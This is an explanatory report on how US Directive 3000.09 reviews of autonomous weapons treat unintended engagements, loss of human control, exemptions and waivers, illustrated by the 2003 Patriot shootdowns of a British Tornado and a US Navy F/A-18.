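# How approval reviews of autonomous weapons assess unintended engagements and loss of human control

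## What counts as an unintended engagement or a loss of control?

An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated it. Before developing or fielding one, a military may put the design through an approval review. Reviewers ask, among other things, how likely the weapon is to strike something nobody meant it to, and whether the people responsible for it can still direct and stop it.

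The most detailed public rules for such a review are in Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) issued in November 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Under the directive, senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and lawyers separately check each weapon against the law of war. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, so newer wording may since have replaced the January 2023 text.

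### Three kinds of weapon

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". To engage a target is to attack it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), this definition arguably covers the Harpy, an Israeli drone that could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters on its own from the early 1990s.

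Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. They select and attack targets by themselves, but are designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), Paul Scharre's line-by-line commentary on the new directive, gives the example of Aegis, the combat system that defends US Navy ships. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 version of the directive.

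A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. With a homing missile, for example, a soldier picks out a tank and fires, and the missile steers itself the rest of the way. A semi-autonomous weapon may also find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as a person still decides what to attack.

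The line between the last category and the other two is unclear in a couple of places, including the phrase "specific target group". In 2023 the Pentagon defined it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and added that a general class or type of target does not qualify. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the document. Under this definition, choosing "any tank of this model" does not count as selecting a target group. The definition does not settle a case that Just Security describes, in which a commander sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks nearby, it is hard to say whether a person selected them.

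The word "intended" is also vague. Anduril, an American arms maker, sells a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each attack. By that account, a weapon technically capable of autonomy is semi-autonomous because its users have chosen to run it that way, and a different setting or order could change its category.

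### Unintended engagement and failure

The formal definition of an unintended engagement is the use of force "against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not ..." as targets. It includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning incidental harm beyond what the law of war, the military's own rules on when it may fire and the commander's intent allow. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for arms-control talks in Geneva, gives examples based on an earlier wording of the definition. One is an accidental attack that kills civilians or friendly troops. Another may be an attack on a properly authorised target if the facts have since changed, for instance because the parties have agreed a ceasefire.

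The standard in every case is human intention. If a commander orders a strike on a building in the mistaken belief that it is a headquarters, and the weapon destroys that building, it has hit the intended target. The mistake was in the intelligence, and no test of the weapon would have revealed it.

The 2012 definition differed slightly, covering force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that human operators had not meant to target. In a joint review of the 2023 text, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic interpreted the new wording as narrowing the definition from any unintended harm to force aimed at the wrong target. They worried about a weapon that harms civilians by damaging civilian infrastructure. But a Pentagon official, speaking anonymously at a briefing for civil society groups, told them the aim had been to broaden the definition.

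Both readings have some merit. If a weapon fires a missile at an airliner and misses, that is an unintended engagement under the 2023 wording but was not under the 2012 wording, which required damage. Conversely, stray damage beside a proper target arguably counted at any level in 2012, but now counts only when the level is unacceptable. The infrastructure example is still partly covered, though, because both versions include the clause on collateral damage, which the two organisations left out when they quoted the definition.

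"Failure" is the wider term. It means an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or a system's inability to perform as its makers designed it to. The causes in the Pentagon's list go well beyond broken parts:

- human error, and confusion between operator and machine;
- malfunctions, coding errors and poor communications;
- cyber-attacks and tampering in the supply chain;
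- jamming (drowning out a signal), spoofing (feeding in a false one), decoys and other enemy countermeasures;
- situations on the battlefield that nobody foresaw.

By this definition, a weapon that attacks a decoy has therefore failed even if it is in perfect working order, and so has a weapon that never goes off. Only some failures end in an unintended engagement, and the directive exists to limit those.

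The directive requires developers to "minimize" unintended engagements, and the Pentagon added a qualification in 2023. To minimize failure is to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not mean reaching "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The drafters plainly wanted to block the argument that the safest weapon is one that is never used. Scharre takes the qualification to mean that the department does not expect zero failures.

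The qualification means that someone has to decide how much error is tolerable given the weapon's purpose, because approval cannot rest on a showing that the weapon will not err. The directive contains no figure, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Human Rights Watch and the clinic object to the premise because they think weapons that attack people or operate without meaningful human control should never engage a target.

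### Two ways to lose control

People use "loss of control" for two different events. In one, an outsider interferes with the weapon, for example by taking over its command link, corrupting its software, or jamming it. In the other, the weapon's own operators can no longer direct or stop it, even though nobody has taken it over. The radio link may have dropped, the display may have misled them, or the engagement may be over before they can react. A single act can cause both events, as when an enemy jams the link to a drone in flight, but they need different remedies. Encryption and tamper-proofing help against outsiders, but they don't help an operator who has only two seconds to understand a display.

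The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, mentioned both unintended engagements and loss of control. The 2023 version omits the phrase "loss of control."

| Passage | 2012 wording | 2023 wording |
|---|---|---|
| What testing and training must achieve | Few failures that could lead to unintended engagements or "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | A system robust enough "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" |
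| What hazards the hardware and software design must match | An unintended engagement or "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | An unintended engagement or "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" |
| What hazards the tests before senior approval must match | An unintended engagement or "loss of control of the system" | An unintended engagement or "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" |

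The revision removed little protection against outsiders. "Interfering" is, if anything, broader than taking control, since a jammer can interfere with a weapon without commanding it. The change in the last row matters more, because the new wording covers only outsiders. The 2012 text there used the phrase without mentioning unauthorised parties, so a reviewer could fairly have read it to include operators losing control of the weapon.

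The 2023 version also omits a 2012 requirement that designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms ensure that a weapon with degraded or lost communications would not select new targets by itself. A weapon intended to select new targets by itself in those conditions would now count as having an autonomous mode and would no longer be classed as semi-autonomous, so the omission makes less difference than it appears to.

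Other passages still deal with operators who cannot intervene. The Department of Defense requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and requires a weapon to break off or obtain further operator input if it cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area. One of the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". But the directive no longer names operators' loss of control as a hazard in itself. It defines minimising failure only in terms of unintended engagements, so a weapon that does not respond to its operators for an hour but hits no unintended target would barely count as a failure.

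Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic called the deletions problematic. They argued that "control" is the right word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act that keep a weapon from doing harm, a point the clinic repeated in its announcement of the review. The Pentagon official replied that the drafters had removed the word "for technical accuracy". The official said the word had raised questions about what control meant and how it differed from judgment, and the drafters found it cleaner to rely on the requirement for human judgment over the use of force.

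### Human judgment or human control

That requirement is the centre of the American position. A weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", a phrase used in both the 2012 and 2023 directives. Many other governments, and most campaigners, prefer "meaningful human control". The two sides have argued over the wording for a decade in Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts specific types of weapons.

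American officials have objected to the term "meaningful human control" for several reasons. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), a statement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the US delegation agreed with other participants that the term is subjective. It added that people shape a weapon's behaviour throughout its development and use, well before the moment of attack. In the 2018 working paper, the United States argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike the machine recommends has full control of the weapon but exercises almost no judgment. Handing control to a machine can also serve human intentions, as when an Air Force system takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed. And some tasks leave no time for manual control. The Phalanx, a ship's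 gun for close defence, hits incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. On this view, no single level of human involvement suits every weapon and setting.

The button-pressing example is good evidence that human control is not enough, but it does not show that control is unnecessary. Advocates of human control also have this case in mind. Human Rights Watch (2018) explained that states add a qualifier such as "meaningful" so that control "should not be illusory". The aircraft example is weaker because the pilot also wants to avoid the ground, and the machine does not have to choose whom to harm.

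The sides disagree mainly about when humans must be involved and whether there is a minimum level of involvement. A commander can exercise judgment before launch, by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon, and then have no further say. The United States (2020) accepts as one legitimate use a weapon that attacks specific targets its operator did not know of when activating it. In ordinary usage, however, "control" suggests influence that continues after launch. The word "appropriate" also sets no minimum level of judgment. American diplomats defend the word as deliberately flexible, but this flexibility means that the directive gives reviewers no fixed test that a design could fail.

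The wording has changed slightly since then. Human Rights Watch (2026) now calls for a ban on systems that by their nature lack "meaningful human control, or context-appropriate human judgment and control", and adds that the substance matters more than the term. In March 2026, more than 70 states backed a binding standard that used one of those two wordings, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The American delegation again rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

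### Words for what the software does

Much of the risk of an unintended engagement comes from the target-recognition model, which is software trained on many labelled examples (photographs, infrared images, radar returns) to determine whether an object is a target. It typically produces a category and a score, such as "tank, 0.93", and the weapon's designers choose how high the score must be before the weapon treats the object as a target. Raising this threshold reduces attacks on things that are not tanks but makes the weapon pass over more real ones.

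Such a model learns only from its examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. It can happen without anyone intending it, for example because of snow on the ground, a new camera, or civilian lorries of a make absent from the training data.

Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance when conditions change in this way. A person who has seen tanks only in summer will usually recognise one in winter, perhaps with less confidence. A brittle model may be very accurate on summer images but little better than chance on winter ones, sometimes with confidence scores that remain high. Scharre connects the problem to a new requirement in the 2023 directive that developers watch for changes in a weapon or its surroundings after fielding and test again where necessary.

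Robustness is the opposite quality, the ability to keep performing when conditions change or an adversary interferes. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters the model's input, its training data or the scene around it to cause errors. For example, an attacker could paint a pattern on a vehicle's roof so that the model misidentifies the vehicle, or slip mislabelled pictures into the training data. Ordinary shift happens by chance, through changes in the weather or on the battlefield, whereas an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage. Such attacks also make the two senses of lost control harder to separate, because someone who can fool the model can influence where the weapon fires without interfering with its command link.

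President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 brings some of these words into policy, and any new version of the directive must be consistent with it. The White House wants military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines a robust system as one that can maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, this is stricter than the 2023 directive, under which testers confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". A developer can meet design requirements without testing the weapon in conditions the designers did not plan for.

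The memorandum defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and to "take corrective action as needed". This is control by the side using the weapon, a sense of the word that the 2023 drafters did not name. The definition sets no time limit, so correction after the missile has landed would seem to satisfy it. The memorandum also covers a wider range of outsiders than the directive does. Agencies must ensure that no adversary or company can disable, degrade or, without the government's knowledge and approval, materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on, so the software's supplier now counts as a party that might interfere with it.

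## Which weapons need senior approval, and what must they show?

News and web searches in early December 2026 found no version of Directive 3000.09 newer than January 2023's. President Trump's memorandum had set a deadline of about 3 September for an update. Just Security described the update as pending on 24 July, and the searches found no later report that the Pentagon had issued it or missed the deadline. The department may have finished it without publicity, in which case some of the 2023 rules are already out of date. Congress should still be told, because the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

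The White House also ordered a review of the directive every year. The Pentagon already had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Michael Horowitz, then its director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters this when the 2023 text came out, according to Breaking Defense. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, nevertheless calls the annual review the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

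The memorandum contains little about what the update should change. The new text has to fit a policy that calls for both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous testing, so a drafter could favor either speed or testing. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he asked in particular about unintended harm to Americans and allies.

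### Weapons that need no senior review

The 2023 directive separates weapons that senior officials must approve from weapons that can go through ordinary procurement. It does not ban any kind of weapon or require a person to approve each attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite this nonexistent requirement.

The senior approval requirement does not apply to some systems, including cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example with a laser. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Horowitz said cyber tools were excluded because other policies already governed them.

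The directive also does not cover systems that are not weapons, which creates a problem with targeting software. CSIS points out that software which combines sensor data, assigns targets and commands a fleet of drones could soon select and engage targets in the directive's sense, while officials still look for autonomy in the drone. CSIS argues that the definition should explicitly cover such software. The 2023 text arguably already covers the software and drone together. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks targets that an operator has selected, and the glossary defines an operator as a person. A drone that takes its targets from software, with no person choosing them, does not meet that description, however simple the drone is. But a reviewer who receives only the drone's paperwork could easily miss this.

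Among the weapons that the directive does cover, the Department of Defense exempts four categories from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, such as ships, or staffed installations against attacks that leave very little time or come in overwhelming numbers, and that select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) as targets;
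- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again selecting only materiel;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, to materiel.

A flow chart in the directive presents these categories as yes-or-no questions, along with a question about whether an earlier approval already covers the weapon. If any answer is "yes", the weapon goes through ordinary procurement. If every answer is "no", it goes to senior review, and if it is not approved there, the chart's instruction is "Do not develop or field the system."

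The defensive category for protecting people covers a weapon only if it responds to time-critical or saturation attacks, which a human gunner could not stop. The category for protecting uncrewed vehicles has no such condition, so a weapon guarding a robot boat could be exempt even when the threat approaches slowly enough for someone to decide on each shot. The word "materiel" excludes weapons that pick out individual soldiers, but it does not clearly exclude weapons that target crewed aircraft, since these are equipment with people inside.

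An exemption waives only the senior review. The weapon still needs realistic testing, controls that operators can understand, a design that allows for human judgment, and a legal review. The procurement rules must also require someone to document, before development and again before fielding, why the weapon qualifies for the exemption. The service developing the weapon initially decides whether to submit it for senior review, and can ask a Pentagon working group for advice but does not have to.

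Every exemption depends on intended use, so a change of use can end it. Commanders in the field must get specific approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its category.

### Two approvals, three signatures each

A weapon with no exemption needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. For a major programme, formal development starts at "Milestone B", the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering a product. For other programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review at the end of technology maturation. Earlier work needs no approval, so a laboratory can build and try out an autonomous weapon before any senior official has to consider it. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology research, according to Breaking Defense.

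Fielding includes making a prototype available for operational use, however it was procured, but excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A prototype therefore needs the second approval before a commander can send it into combat.

The Department of Defense requires three officials to approve development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. It requires a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Any one of the three officials can stop a weapon at either stage by withholding approval.

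The 2023 version created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to do preparatory work for the four signing officials. It includes representatives of those officials or their staffs, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, and the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office oversees the most realistic trials. The last three do not sign approvals. The testing director judges whether weapons under that office's oversight have met the standards for testing, but under the directive, the director cannot block approval even if the evidence seems insufficient. Only government employees and serving military personnel may sit on the group, which excludes manufacturers and outside scientists.

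A reorganisation may make this arrangement somewhat harder to maintain. The Department of War's 29 June memorandum, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), put one manager in charge of smaller aerial drones, most uncrewed boats, ground robots and the software that runs swarms, except for programmes already classed as major. This manager makes the milestone decisions, judges when a system is ready for mass production and can halt fielding.

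The memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09, and it leaves the under secretary for policy in the lead on policy, so the senior review presumably remains a separate requirement. But on procurement of these drones, the manager now ranks above every official except the secretary and deputy secretary. The memorandum, which calls speed of execution "paramount", orders the under secretary for acquisition to support the manager. The same under secretary must also decide under the directive whether the manager's autonomous weapons are fit to field.

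### The waiver

Any of the four signing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in a case of "urgent military need". The directive does not define the phrase or limit how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the waiver when it revised the policy.

A waiver can remove the approvals and the lists of what officials must verify before giving them. It does not affect the rules on testing, human judgment and legal review, which are in other parts of the directive. A weapon with a waiver should therefore still have test results and a lawyer's opinion, but the three officials need not have examined them together and agreed that they were good enough.

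The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (text in AGORA) now requires the secretary to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. The duty also applies to any directive that replaces this one. Congress learns of a waiver only after it is granted, possibly after the weapon's first use. The drone manager reports to the deputy secretary, so the official who can excuse drones from review also oversees the effort to field them in large numbers.

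### What officials must verify

The officials must verify seven things before development and seven before fielding. Five subjects appear on both lists. The table groups the items by subject and marks the hazard each item mainly addresses.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over force | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training let them do so, with due care and within the law | Operators unable to judge |
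| Time and area | The weapon's design keeps engagements within the intended time, area and other limits; otherwise it breaks off or obtains operator input | No matching item | Unintended engagement; operators unable to stop it |
| Non-targets | The design and the plan for its use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets | No matching item | Unintended engagement |
| Safety and security | The design minimises failures, including through anti-tamper devices and cybersecurity | These protections are in place, along with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use | Unintended engagement; outside interference |
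| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests that include enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly | Unintended engagement; outside interference |
| Training | No matching item | Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them to understand the weapon's limits | Operators unable to judge |
| Controls | No matching item | Trained operators can understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch functions on and off | Operators unable to judge or stop it |
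| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles for AI | Deployment and use will follow them | All three |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review | Unlawful weapons or uses |

The development decision rests mostly on designs and plans, since there may be nothing to test yet. By the time of fielding, officials should have evidence from trials. Yet the two items that bear most directly on hitting the wrong target, time and area limits and the risk to non-targets, appear only on the list for the development decision.

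The directive's general policy fills part of the gap. Testing of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must give "sufficient confidence" that it finishes engagements within the intended time and area, and officials see the test results before fielding. The policy is weaker on risk to non-targets. The results must be appropriate to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, but nobody has to confirm separately that the danger to bystanders matches what the designers predicted. The under secretary for research, who approved the design and whose office evaluates the tests during development, also doesn't sign the approval for fielding and has only a representative on the working group at that stage.

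Neither list sets a numerical threshold, so officials decide how strong the evidence must be. A weapon that could do great harm by mistake needs stronger evidence than one that could do little. At the development stage, officials check that the design "accounts for" risks to non-targets. A design team could satisfy this requirement by describing the risk and explaining why it is worth taking.

Operators need clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, but neither list requires that they be able to call off an attack already under way. Only operator-supervised weapons must allow this, by definition. The department's AI principles do call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. For a munition out of radio contact, the main safeguard is the rule that it must break off the attack by itself if it cannot keep to the intended limits. This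 rule works only as well as the munition's software detects problems. If the munition mistakes a bus for a tank within the permitted area and time, it has broken no limit it can measure.

The requirement for quick reprogramming is meant to let engineers correct "unintended system behaviors" found after fielding. The drafters evidently expected testing to miss some faults. The precaution is sensible, but quick updates also give intruders a way into the system, which makes the security requirement on the same list more important. An update that substantially changes the weapon can require a new review.

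### Three invented weapons

A missile-defence system on a crewed warship needs no senior review if a sailor at a console can halt it in time. Its radar detects incoming missiles, and its software chooses which to intercept and fires. The system is not semi-autonomous, because it selects targets by itself once the crew has switched it on. But the sailor's ability to halt it makes it operator-supervised, its targets are missiles, which are materiel, and it protects a crewed ship from an attack that leaves seconds to respond.

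If the designers removed the sailor's ability to halt the system, it would lose the exemption and need both approvals. If the navy put the system on an uncrewed ship and supervised it from shore, it could still qualify under the category for defending uncrewed vessels. But a commander who wanted to use it to attack enemy boats along a coast would need specific approval first, because that use would no longer be defensive.

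The next weapon is a munition that flies over a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for up to an hour and dives on any tank of one model. An operator has chosen the model, the area and the hour. The munition is still autonomous despite this considerable human judgment, because a model of tank is not a specific target group and so no person has selected the targets. Because it is lethal and built for attack, no exemption applies, and it needs approval before development and again before fielding. If an operator watched by video and could abort the attack, the munition would be operator-supervised but still not exempt, since the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence.

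Reviewers could ask about several ways this munition might hit non-targets. The enemy may have sold the same vehicle model to a neutral neighbour, friendly troops may be driving captured ones, or a crew may be trying to surrender. The box and the time limit reduce these risks only if someone knows what else is likely to be inside the box during that hour.

Suppose the maker now changes the software so that the munition sends back a picture of each tank and waits for an operator to select it. If this is its only mode, the munition is semi-autonomous and does not need senior review, even though the airframe, warhead and target-recognition model are unchanged. If the maker keeps the old mode for when the radio link fails, the munition still needs both approvals, because under the directive a weapon with both kinds of mode counts as autonomous.

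In the last case, based on Just Security's example of the drone swarm and the scattering tanks, the drones arrive twenty minutes after the sighting. A person selected the targets at launch, because a particular formation counts as a specific target group. If the swarm has no autonomous mode, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

The swarm's classification depends on what it does when the formation is no longer there, and some cases are easy to classify. If it breaks off the attack, or sends pictures to an operator who picks out tanks one by one, it remains semi-autonomous. If a surveillance aircraft has followed each tank since the first sighting and sends the swarm their positions, the swarm is still attacking the tanks that the commander chose. If it attacks any tank of the right model that it finds, it is acting like the munition over the box, which needed senior approval.

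The difficult case is a swarm whose software searches for tanks that probably belonged to the formation. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank covers ten kilometres in twenty minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres, three times the area of the munition's box. Other tanks of the same model may be in that circle. The directive requires a "discrete group" but does not specify whether a group is still discrete once it has dispersed, how long a commander's selection lasts, or how likely it must be that a tank is one of those selected.

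This swarm is hard to classify as semi-autonomous, though a case could be argued. The directive lets semi-autonomous weapons search for, identify and track possible targets, and it includes homing munitions that lock on to a target only after launch. The swarm might seem similar, since the commander chose the group of tanks and the swarm is finding it again. But the directive accepts those munitions only if users follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that, when the munition's seeker switches on, the only targets it can detect are the ones an operator selected. Twenty minutes after the sighting, with the tanks dispersed, users can no longer offer much assurance of that. Limiting the swarm to a fixed search area helps only if the area holds no other tanks.

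The directive also defines target selection as identifying "an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". When the swarm's software decides that a lone tank under some trees was part of the formation, it makes that identification without any person having seen the tank. The better reading is that the swarm has become an autonomous weapon. Just Security leans the same way, saying that the search would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order. It adds that if the swarm then attacked unlawfully, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the first target would be responsible.

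The developer has to decide long before launch what the swarm will do if the formation scatters, because the weapon's category depends on how it is intended to work. Tanks threatened by air attack can be expected to scatter, so the developer cannot treat the problem as unforeseeable. If the swarm is meant to hunt for the survivors by itself, the honest course is to submit it for senior review from the start. If the specification says only that the swarm attacks "the selected formation", a service could document it as semi-autonomous in good faith, and the three officials might never learn what its software does after the formation scatters.

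## How have automated weapons come to attack the wrong targets?

The best-documented mistakes come from air defence, which armies and navies have automated for decades because missiles can arrive too fast for people to handle every step. Most of these weapons would probably not need senior review under the 2023 directive's exemptions for supervised defences, but their accident records are still some of the best evidence of what goes wrong when a computer classifies targets in a real war.

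### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar finds an object, its computer classifies the object, and the battery launches an interceptor. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, explained in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Under the directive's definitions, Patriot in automatic mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

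Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting ballistic missiles at the edge of space during a nuclear war. Patriot works much lower, in more crowded air, and Hawley's early studies found its software too brittle for that setting. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews had needed the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles and the Army had come to trust it.

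During the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage. Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

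Two of Patriot's eleven engagements were therefore against its own side. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software and military accidents, gives a higher share, three in twelve. In the third incident, Patriot never fired. Its radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and attacked it with a missile.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. A Patriot battery below displayed it with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, coming straight at the crew. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide. They launched a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

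The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors. One was how Patriot's computer recognised missiles. It used an object's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending to land met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

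The aircraft's IFF set had a fault, most likely a power failure. Ground crew had tested its encrypted code, Mode 4, before take-off, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the set answered any query during the mission. Some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The air force had a procedure for aircraft with broken IFF, but the crew did not know theirs was broken and so had no reason to follow it.

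Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry counted this as another contributory factor. It may have mattered less than the others, because a transponder without power could hardly have replied in Mode 1 either.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the battery reached its headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the computer chose to fire. In the British account, people launched the missile, relying on a label from the computer that they had little means of checking.

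US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave a narrower explanation. According to the Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's faulty IFF transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The British inquiry agreed on both points but also faulted the rules. That difference matters for approval because a weapon review could catch loose classification criteria and a rule that lets crews fire based on them, whereas a broken transponder is the aircraft owner's responsibility.

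Ding quotes Scharre's finding that operational testing had already shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault or added it to operators' training.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, the commanders wanted a second look before any engagement.

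On 2 April Patriot's computer generated a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding adds that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries under the battalion were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the missile's predicted position, found no missile there, and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

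This is the clearest unintended engagement of the cases here, since on Hawley's account the director had not decided to fire at anything. The standby setting, a safeguard meant to add a human decision, contributed to the engagement. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, making them ready to fire also made them fire. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

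The official version is less specific. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings, according to a *Washington Post* story reproduced by the AI Incident Database. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary did not explain the misidentification. Hawley doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. The two versions are compatible if the radars created the ghost track while following White's jet.

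They differ more sharply over blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, and says the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. There is too little public evidence to settle whether the crew broke the rules, but either way, a reprimand would not have changed how the launchers worked.

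### Rare errors and very many aircraft

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls behind the incidents. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. Air defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's displays, software and operating rules were better suited to a heavy missile attack than to the war crews were fighting. The system operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust it.

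The board also pointed out that there had been many chances for error, since coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights and there were about 60 Patriot units. If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been roughly 2.5 million observations. At one fatal error per million observations, the expected number of shootdowns is between two and three. The two that occurred therefore don't prove that the equipment was often wrong. A trial with a few hundred flights would very probably miss an error rate this low.

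The ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles made matters worse, with over 4,000 friendly flights for each missile that Patriot engaged. If the computer had labelled one friendly flight in 5,000 as a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms over the campaign, against nine real missiles, and a crew that fired at every alarm would have been wrong nearly half the time. Trusting the computer makes sense when almost everything approaching is hostile, which was far from true in Iraq.

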